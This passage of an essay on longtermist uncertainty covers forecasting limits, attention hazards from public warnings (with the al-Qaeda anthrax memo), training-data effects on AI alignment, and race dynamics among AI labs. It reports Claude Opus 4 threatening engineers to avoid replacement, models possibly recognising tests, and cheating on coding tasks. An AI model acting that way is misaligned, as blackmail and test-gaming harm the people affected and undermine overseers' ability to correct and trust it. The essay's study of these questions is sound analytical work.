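Gregory Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, thinks people already have some basis for estimating the value of unknown outcomes. Skilled forecasters can say roughly when a war will end without listing every way it might end, and even their snap judgements are clearly better than chance. If informed guesses about which project is better are also slightly better than chance, Lewis thinks we should follow them.

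There is decent evidence that people can forecast world events months or a few years ahead, but less evidence for longer horizons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions declined towards chance about five years out, although Tarsney points out that it stayed above chance. Tarsney also cites Fye and colleagues, who concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, and a 2019 survey by Luke Muehlhauser, in which many forecasts with horizons of ten years or more were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. Tarsney knew of no set of forecasts that could show how accurately people predict events more than a century ahead.

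Judgements about the whole future will never have a track record, because nobody will find out whether, for example, a donation improved the next million years. Someone who forecasts the end of a war, by contrast, eventually finds out whether they were right and can learn from it.

Longtermists can reasonably reply that they may not need to see so far ahead. If advanced AI soon sets the course of civilisation permanently, the decisive events could happen within ten years. DiGiovanni answers that the future is hard to predict because it is unfamiliar, and that a decade of extremely fast change could be as hard to foresee now as a century was in 1900. Top forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debates. If their skill at predicting wars and elections carried over to this subject, they would presumably agree more.

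Forecasters usually estimate quantities such as the chance of a catastrophe, but a donor needs to know how much a particular project would change that chance. This often means comparing two tiny probabilities. Suppose a project is estimated to have a 3-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2-in-a-million chance of causing one. If the first estimate is too high by a factor of two, the project does more harm than good. DiGiovanni knows of no evidence that anyone can predict such rare effects that precisely.

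So the forecasting record supports best guesses about some steps in the causal chain, such as whether a government will sign a treaty or a company will follow a safety rule. It could narrow the range of estimates for a project whose success depends mostly on such events. It provides much less support for guesses about how good the resulting future would be.

DiGiovanni doubts we can say that guesses about the far future are even better than a coin toss, since our intuitions might reflect the biases in our list of considerations more than the truth. This seems a little too pessimistic. For a guess to be no better than a coin toss, its biases would have to cancel out whatever real knowledge went into it, and that would be a coincidence too. DiGiovanni could accept this and still maintain that nobody knows whether the knowledge or the biases are stronger. Even if the knowledge is stronger, a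 slight advantage over chance may be too mild a sweetener to settle which option is better.

### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West is more optimistic in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), and argues that unawareness is often just a lack of time to think and that people can estimate how likely further thought is to change their minds.

Suppose you know that people who give up beef partly replace it with meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for every calorie they provide. A campaign against beef could then increase the total time that animals spend suffering on farms. Someone who points this out is showing you a consequence of what you already knew that you hadn't worked out, without giving you any new evidence.

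Let *v* be your current estimate of how much better option A is than option B, and let V* be the estimate you would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that a rational person can't predict which way further thought will move *v*. If you could foresee that thinking harder would lower your estimate, you should lower it now. This has two consequences. Your current estimate is the average of all the final estimates you might reach, and your future changes of mind are uncorrelated, so the expected squares of those changes add up to the variance of V*. Call this total *R*. The chance that reflection would reverse your verdict is then at most:

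P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

This is Cantelli's inequality, and it holds whatever the shape of the distribution. If *v* is 10 and the square root of *R* is also 10, the chance of a reversal is at most 50%. The limit falls to 20% if the square root of *R* is 5, and to about 1% if the square root is 1.

To estimate *R*, West looks at how much the person has changed their mind so far. The main assumption is that people first think of the considerations they judge most important. Suppose your first four considerations moved your estimate by 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. If the pattern continues, the remaining ones will move it by 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the squares of these numbers add up to about 1.3. With *v* at 10, the chance of a reversal is then at most about 1.3%. But if the next consideration moved the estimate by 12, you would have to raise *R* and keep thinking.

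The chess engine Stockfish does something similar. It doesn't have time to work out every consequence of a move, so it takes into account how often its top-ranked move has changed. In West's example, the top-ranked move changes at the 16th round of the search and again at the 18th. The engine stops at the 20th, when the same move has come out best three times in a row.

Pedro Afonso, commenting on the essay, objected that chess engines do well because they have learned from huge numbers of similar games, and can fail badly in positions unlike those games. West accepts that this kind of doubt applies to the estimate of *R*, though not to the inequality. West also grants that the limit on the chance of a reversal might be high, and that the final verdict could still be wrong because it relies on bad information.

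A deeper problem is that the model starts with a single number for *v*. If *v* is already the average of every verdict you might reach, the considerations you are missing don't change it on average. This is the cancelling argument again, applied to changes of mind instead of outcomes. It is reasonable for someone with a definite best estimate, but DiGiovanni's objection is that impartial altruists don't have one. A donor whose estimates range from −12 to +24, for example, wouldn't know which value to use for *v*.

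More time to think wouldn't remove every kind of unawareness, either. Steele and Stefánsson note that before the late 19th century people didn't have the concept of an electron, and the alchemists who discovered gunpowder couldn't have worked out the future of warfare by thinking longer. West would class many such cases as ordinary uncertainty about facts, and thinks the most convincing reversals on record are of this type. West may be right, but a donor who wants to know whether a project's overall effect is positive or negative has to allow for missing facts and concepts as well as unfinished calculations.

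West and DiGiovanni also disagree about how often new considerations reverse people's verdicts. West asks for cases in which people were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni's best candidate is the campaign against beef. Another is early publicity about the dangers of AI, which may have encouraged people to found AI companies. West replies that some people had raised this possibility years earlier, so the others misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni still counts this example because they knew of the risk only in outline.

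West adds that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, used to talk a lot about finding new crucial considerations but now mostly refine what they were already discussing in 2016. This is some evidence that *R* has fallen for them, but the same thing would happen if they had stopped looking or all read the same things. They could get better evidence by writing down their estimate for each project now and recording the size and cause of every later change.

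## How warnings about a danger can attract people to it

DiGiovanni gives early publicity about the dangers of AI as one example of an effort that achieved the opposite of its aim, because it may have encouraged people to found AI companies. Other warnings can backfire in the same way, since anyone who wants people to take a danger seriously has to talk about it and can't control who hears.

Drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data raises the risk, even if it is already public. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has to work out which of many possible methods is the most promising, and a government that constantly talks about defending against viruses gives them a good idea of where to look. Defenders' conclusions also become more useful to an attacker as defenders get better at finding their own worst weaknesses.

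An attention hazard can arise even when every relevant fact has been public for decades, so the fact that information is already public isn't enough to show that repeating it is safe. Leaking new facts creates different hazards. Publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal virus creates what Bostrom calls a data hazard, and spreading the general idea of a fission bomb creates an idea hazard.

An attention hazard arises when a warning draws dangerous people to the thing it warns about. This also differs from the worry that one problem crowds out another. In 2023, critics complained of crowding out when they said that talk of human extinction was diverting regulators from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms.

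### Defenders and would-be users

Suppose that without a warning we expect one attempt at a certain attack over the next decade, with a 10% chance of success. An expert then warns the public about it, and defenders improve security, which cuts the chance of success to 6% per attempt. But the warning also gives other people the idea, and the expected number of attempts rises to two. Expected successes go from 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 to 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, so the warning has backfired even though the defences improved a lot.

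In general, if N is the expected number of attempts and s is the chance that each succeeds, a warning raises the expected number of successes when:

N(with warning) / N(without) > s(without) / s(with)

Here the right-hand side is 10/6, or about 1.67, so the warning does good as long as attempts rise by less than 67%. Small changes to the story can reverse the result:

| Situation | Expected successes without the warning | Expected successes with it |
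|---|---|---|
| One attempt becomes two | 1 × 10% = 0.10 | 2 × 6% = 0.12 |
| Twenty attempts become twenty-one | 20 × 10% = 2.00 | 21 × 6% = 1.26 |
| One attempt becomes two, but the newcomer has only a 2% chance | 1 × 10% = 0.10 | 6% + 2% = 0.08 |

So attention hazards are worst for obscure dangers that few people are trying to exploit, which are also the dangers defenders are most likely to have missed. Timing also matters, because if interest rises at once but better defences take five years to build, the expected rate of successes doubles in the meantime.

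The problem mostly disappears when a danger has no would-be users. For example, someone who hears a warning about asteroids can't direct one at Earth without first developing the technology to move it.

A person deciding whether to issue a warning may be able to name all these effects and still not know whether the warning would do more good than harm. Defenders respond with budgets, laws and meetings, which are easy to see, while would-be attackers usually keep their interest secret. Someone who judges past warnings by their visible results will therefore tend to count the benefits and miss the harms.

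### What al-Qaeda's memo shows

At least one attacker has described being attracted by a warning. In late 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul, which the seller said had come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official confirmed al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them.

The files included a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent Atef on 15 April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by voicing worries again and again about how easy such weapons were to make. He and Atef started a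 weapons programme the next month.

This is good evidence, though limited. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to invent the story. He doesn't identify the warnings, but Pita and Gunaratna mention one candidate. In November 1997, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Someone allegedly later found a photograph of him doing this in Afghanistan.

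But al-Qaeda probably wanted weapons of mass destruction anyway. It already had a committee for them in the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo used nerve gas. Harmouch (2026) attributes it to a longstanding ambition. These accounts are compatible with the memo if the ambition came first and the warnings helped to steer it towards biology. That would be a case of Bostrom's search problem, but the warnings would have changed which weapon al-Qaeda pursued more than whether it pursued one.

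The programme also failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist in charge couldn't get the materials he needed. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the United States and its allies attacked Afghanistan in October 2001.

Other groups have done little better. Peter Bergen (CTC Sentinel, 2026) reviews terrorists' attempts to use such weapons and finds a long series of crude devices that killed few people. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, but its subway attack killed 13 people. A leading American weapons researcher killed five people with anthrax letters in 2001. By comparison, a man with semi-automatic guns and no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

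Warnings may therefore have saved lives so far if they diverted some terrorists from guns to biological weapons. This matters less to someone worried about existential risk, because one very successful biological attack could outweigh all the failed ones. Still, a fair estimate of the harm warnings cause has to subtract the harm the attackers would have done otherwise.

The memo also suggests that the most dangerous warnings are those that understate how hard a weapon is to make. Zawahiri was impressed by the claim that the weapons were easy to make, but they weren't easy for al-Qaeda. A more accurate warning might have been less tempting.

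Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may now be lowering the barriers. He cites a July 2026 test in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen provided information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. He also takes warnings from the heads of AI companies, rather than from politicians, as a sign that the danger is real. If the barriers do fall, attention hazards will get worse, because an honest warning will have to include the tempting claim that the weapons have become easier to make, and each extra person it attracts will be more likely to succeed. In the table's last row, raising the newcomer's chance of success from 2% to 6% makes the warning harmful again.

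Defenders can also make things worse. According to Bergen, fear that terrorists would obtain such weapons helped lead the Bush administration into Iraq in 2003. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians, and the war helped create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later set off crude chlorine bombs. The simple model leaves out the possibility that defenders respond to a warning by starting a war, because it assumes that they respond by lowering the attackers' chance of success.

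### Did warnings help create the leading AI companies?

The claim about AI companies centres on Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to take superintelligent AI seriously and now one of the most pessimistic about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches human abilities in every area. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

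Altman's claim about OpenAI is a founder's own account, but he made it in a public tweet during a disagreement with Yudkowsky, and he may have meant to annoy a critic by saying he had caused the thing he hates. His claim about DeepMind is weaker evidence because he didn't found it, but other people give similar accounts. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes Yudkowsky's influence on a DeepMind cofounder and on the early AI investments of Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist. Hagey also traces OpenAI's origins partly to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress.

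However, it isn't clear that the *warnings* attracted people to AI. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring superintelligence about sooner, as Hagey notes, and became a pessimist later. Someone who argues that AI could be the most powerful technology in history and might kill everyone is making two claims, and an investor can be excited by the first and ignore the second. Much of what Altman describes could have come from the first claim alone.

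*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* goes further, claiming that safety activity contributed to varying extents to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't explain how. Anthropic differs from the other two because its founders were people at OpenAI who already worried about safety. They would presumably describe the company as an attempt to reduce the risk, so whether its founding counts as an unwanted side effect depends on whether that attempt is working.

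Even if concern about AI contributed to all three, we can't know whether it made things worse without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Altman's description of the period suggests that a few supporters could make a big difference. He told Bloomberg, in an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes, that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it.

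On the other hand, the technology was already improving. Ilya Sutskever, whom Altman recruited as OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped create AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in images far better than earlier ones. Results like that would have attracted money and talent even if nobody had written about superintelligence. The same companies might have appeared a few years later, or Google and Facebook might have led the field without them.

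It is also hard to say which of these histories would have been safer. A later start would have left more time for safety research. But without the early concern about risk, AI companies might have been led by people who didn't take the danger seriously. On the other hand, more companies means more competition between developers. Altman's tweet is decent evidence that Yudkowsky helped cause OpenAI's founding, but very weak evidence about whether the world would be safer if he had kept quiet.

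### Stories about dangerous AI as training data

Warnings about AI may also affect AI systems. Developers train language models on internet text, which includes safety research and science fiction about AIs that deceive people and seize power. If a model learns from this text how AIs typically act, it may act that way when it is told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

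Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters). They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, about AIs in risky situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each version to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned answer to thousands of questions about what it would do in such situations. The added documents covered the scenarios in only one of the two sets of questions.

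| Training text | Misaligned answers, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned answers, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

We can't tell from the filtering result how much of the difference was caused by warnings about AI risk, because the filter also removed general discussion of AI and depictions of evil robots. Adding documents about badly behaved AI is closer to what happens when people publish more warnings. This raised the rate of misaligned answers by six percentage points on questions that matched the documents, but didn't raise it on other questions.

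These numbers describe the models before post-training, when developers teach a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant. After post-training, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour gave fewer misaligned answers than the version trained on ordinary text. But Tice and colleagues also found that some ways of adding such documents late in training made the finished model worse. They note that their models are much less capable than the best ones, and that choosing between two answers is a crude test of behaviour.

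OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about misaligned AIs, another on 230,000 about aligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did worst and the one trained on documents about aligned AIs did best, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. In realistic conversations, both of these copies behaved at least as well as the third. In tests where the model could act on its own, such as coding tasks it could only pass by cheating, the three copies' average results didn't differ significantly.

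OpenAI's researchers can't fully explain why documents about bad behaviour sometimes improved a model's behaviour. They suggest that such documents might make failures stand out more, which could help the model learn good behaviour from later training. They also mention a more worrying possibility, that models trained on these documents are better at recognising tests.

Researchers at Anthropic are more inclined to blame stories. In tests before its release in 2025, the company's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced, and Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now traces this to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, in an unfamiliar scenario the model relied on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, most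 likely from science fiction. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training a model on positive stories about AI and documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude. This shows that positive stories can help. The researchers didn't train a model without the negative stories, so the result doesn't show that those stories caused the problem. If science fiction is to blame, most of it would remain even if safety researchers stopped publishing.

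So far, this seems a weak reason to keep quiet about AI risk. The harmful effect is small in most of these experiments and often disappears with further training, and adding better examples is an easy remedy. Removing the warnings would also have drawbacks. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of its authors said the team didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because models would then understand the risks less well and be less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers.

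### The case for speaking out

Keeping quiet about a danger has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned senior US officials that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. The warnings were highly classified, so they created no attention hazard, but the officials discounted them. Officials might have discounted a public warning too, but it would have reached people who could ask why nobody was acting on it.

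Public warnings can also build support for policies that experts couldn't get adopted on their own. In 2023, after prominent researchers and company leaders signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the British government held an international summit on AI safety and the US president issued an executive order covering a wide range of AI harms. The release of much more capable models that year probably also contributed to both.

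AI companies train their models to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI announced further protections against biological misuse in July 2025. Users can sometimes get around these refusals by disguising their questions, but a company that had never heard of the danger would have had no reason to build such defences.

Trying to suppress a warning can backfire too. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

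*Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* lists attention hazards among the main dangers, but maintains that people should still do some of this work. This seems sensible, especially since there are options between silence and full publicity. Someone who finds a weakness in a laboratory's security can tell the laboratory first. Someone who wants more money for pandemic preparedness can describe the damage a pandemic would do without ranking the ways to start one. These precautions keep most of the benefit for defenders while giving less help to people who might exploit the danger.

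Bostrom likes to believe that studying existential risks reduces them on balance, but doesn't try to measure the effect. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, as putting the chance that AI safety work does more good than harm below 51%. The list suggests perhaps 60% for the work done so far, but says this estimate could easily change.

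Researchers could get better evidence on whether warnings attract attackers by comparing dangers that experts publicised with similar ones they didn't, and by checking captured documents for where attackers got their ideas. They would have to examine all the available documents, because a memo that cites a warning is much more likely to become famous than a hundred files that don't. They would also need to know how much the warning improved defences, which governments could measure by testing those defences before and after it.

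Attacks are too rare for us to detect a warning's effect just by counting them. If we expect one attempt per decade, there is a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If a warning raises the expected number to two, there is a 41% chance of seeing one or none. A decade of counts would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the warning had doubled the number of attempts.

For the AI companies, letters and emails from the time would be more convincing than later tweets, particularly if they showed what the founders and investors planned to do without the warnings. The effect of training text is the easiest to study, because a developer can train the same model twice. In the most useful comparison, the developer would remove only the warnings about AI risk from one model's training text, keep the science fiction and everything else, and put both models through full safety training before testing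 them.

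## How safety measures can hold back the most careful actors

Rules, boycotts, pledges and pauses can backfire because the people most likely to follow them are usually the ones who were already careful. In a race to build a dangerous technology, slowing these people down may let someone who takes fewer precautions finish first. This effect is known as differential slowdown, and most of the debate about it concerns AI companies.

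### When only one side obeys

Suppose two labs are racing to build the first superintelligent AI. The careful lab has a 70% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 5% chance of losing control of the AI. The reckless lab has a 30% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 30% chance of losing control. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%.

Now suppose only the careful lab follows a proposed set of safety rules. Its failure rate drops to 3%, but the extra work cuts its chance of winning to 50%. Total risk rises to 16.5%, even though one lab has become safer and the other hasn't changed.

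| Who follows the rules | Careful lab wins | Careful lab's failure rate | Reckless lab's failure rate | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Only the careful lab | 50% | 3% | 30% | 16.5% |
| Only the careful lab, which becomes perfectly safe | 50% | 0% | 30% | 15.0% |
| Both labs | 70% | 3% | 15% | 6.6% |

In the last row, the rules halve the reckless lab's failure rate and slow both labs equally. Neither lab gains an advantage in the race, and the risk falls by almost half.

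In general, let p be the careful lab's chance of winning, f its failure rate and r the reckless lab's failure rate, with p′ and f′ for the values after the careful lab adopts the rules. If the reckless lab ignores them, total risk rises when:

(p − p′)(r − f′) > p(f − f′)

The left side is the harm from the reckless lab winning more often, 5.4 percentage points here. The right side is the benefit from making the careful lab safer, only 1.4 points. The rules would do more harm than good if they reduced the careful lab's chance of winning by more than about five points.

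The result also depends on how reckless the rival is. If the rival's failure rate were 8% instead of 30%, the same one-sided rules would reduce total risk from 5.9% to 5.5%.

A boycott can have a similar effect. Engineers who worry about AI probably prefer to work for the lab they consider the most careful. If they all refuse to work on AI, that lab loses the most staff.

### The race to the precipice

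A race can also make people who would rather be careful act recklessly. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The probability that the world avoids disaster is the winner's s.

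A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there isn't one, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams are racing and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader would like to be safer, but it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster because the follower would overtake it at any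 higher level.

If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
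| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

The table shows the main results of *Racing to the precipice*. More teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information can also increase it. Teams that know they are almost level have a reason to give up nearly all their safety, whereas teams that don't know where they stand can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would change who wins.

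Surprisingly, the model also implies that a drastic safety pledge can reduce the risk of disaster when a modest one would increase it. Suppose the leader with the lead of 0.3 promises to raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.8. The follower now overtakes with a safety level of just under 0.5, and the risk rises from 40% to 50%. If the leader instead promises perfect safety, the follower can win with a level of almost 0.7, and the risk falls to about 30%, because the follower uses some of the extra time to be careful. A rival who thought the danger was imaginary wouldn't do that, and the result would be more like the example of the two labs.

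Reducing enmity is safer than slowing one team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study an agreement under which companies would share any enormous profits from AI, which would make losing the race less bad. If such an agreement lowered e from 1 to 0.5 for two fully informed teams, the risk would fall from 67% to 42%, and neither team would have to trust the other to go slowly.

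### Later models and an experiment

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single decision. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads it over many rounds, in which safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1 while unsafe ones move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends this game to populations with a structure that determines who competes with whom. Developers split the benefit of each round in proportion to their speed. If a developer becomes 50% faster by cutting corners, it gets 60% of the benefit in every round against a safe rival and finishes a 30-step race in 20 rounds.

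In *To regulate or not*, only the unsafe developer suffers if something goes wrong, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker when a disaster would hit everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the developers' decisions at all. Roughly, a developer that expects a rival to take the same risk anyway can't protect itself by holding back, so it compares only the prizes for coming first and second.

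*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two other recent models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms decide how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. They can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. It is also harder for them to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

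That last result seems to contradict the finding that information is dangerous. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't make a deal, so they can only react to information about a rival. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. Publishing capabilities could therefore increase the risk before there is an agreement and reduce it afterwards.

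These models are theoretical, so they can't show how real people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. The experiment tested whether players responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the race. As the title indicates, players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it suggests that one-sided measures can also fail because a careful actor that falls behind as a result of its own pledge may drop the pledge.

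### Pausing alone

Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) released a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026 without that commitment.

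Anthropic's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), closely resembles the example of the two labs. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

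The reasoning is sound if pausing would have made Anthropic much less likely to lead and its rivals were much more dangerous. But Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of either question, since it also had a commercial reason to keep going. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. If every leading company considers itself the careful one, they can all use this argument and none will stop. A company could reduce the problem by promising to pause if its main rivals do, which puts it at no disadvantage while they keep going.

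Companies have still accepted shorter delays on their own. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on security. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

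These delays show that "pause or keep racing" is too simple a choice. A company that is several months ahead can lose six weeks and still be ahead, and a short delay could easily take away less than the five points that the careful lab in the example had to spare. But the delays don't show that a long pause would be harmless, and the old pledge could have stopped Anthropic for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards.

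### Limits that everyone accepts

The example of the two labs suggests the obvious remedy of binding both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for doing this in stages. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and left the limits on progress to be agreed with others. This fits the logic of differential slowdown, because evaluators slow a company down much less than a pause does.

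Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI would behave. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause that comes too early could use up a careful lab's lead for little benefit.

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to push perplexity below certain levels until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure is better. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities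 at around 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with a broader proposal on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for shared standards so that cautious labs don't put themselves at a disadvantage.

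Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that this measure has serious drawbacks as a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, where loss is the logarithm of perplexity and the score combines many tests of ability:

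| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Even if it applied to every developer, such a limit would hold back a company that relied on pretraining and barely affect one that relied on reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warns that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

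Pachocki had already listed his measure's failure to count such advances as a weakness, and Kaplan agrees that the industry needs shared limits, so they disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Several checks are harder to cheat than one, but they also give companies more to argue about.

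If a slowdown restricts the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, a company can cheat by relabeling that work as safety research. Honest companies would then slow down while dishonest ones kept going, which brings back the original problem. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather have a definition that wrongly restricts some harmless work than one that lets companies disguise capabilities work. They mostly ignore activities that use little computing power, since policing them would take a lot of effort for a small gain.

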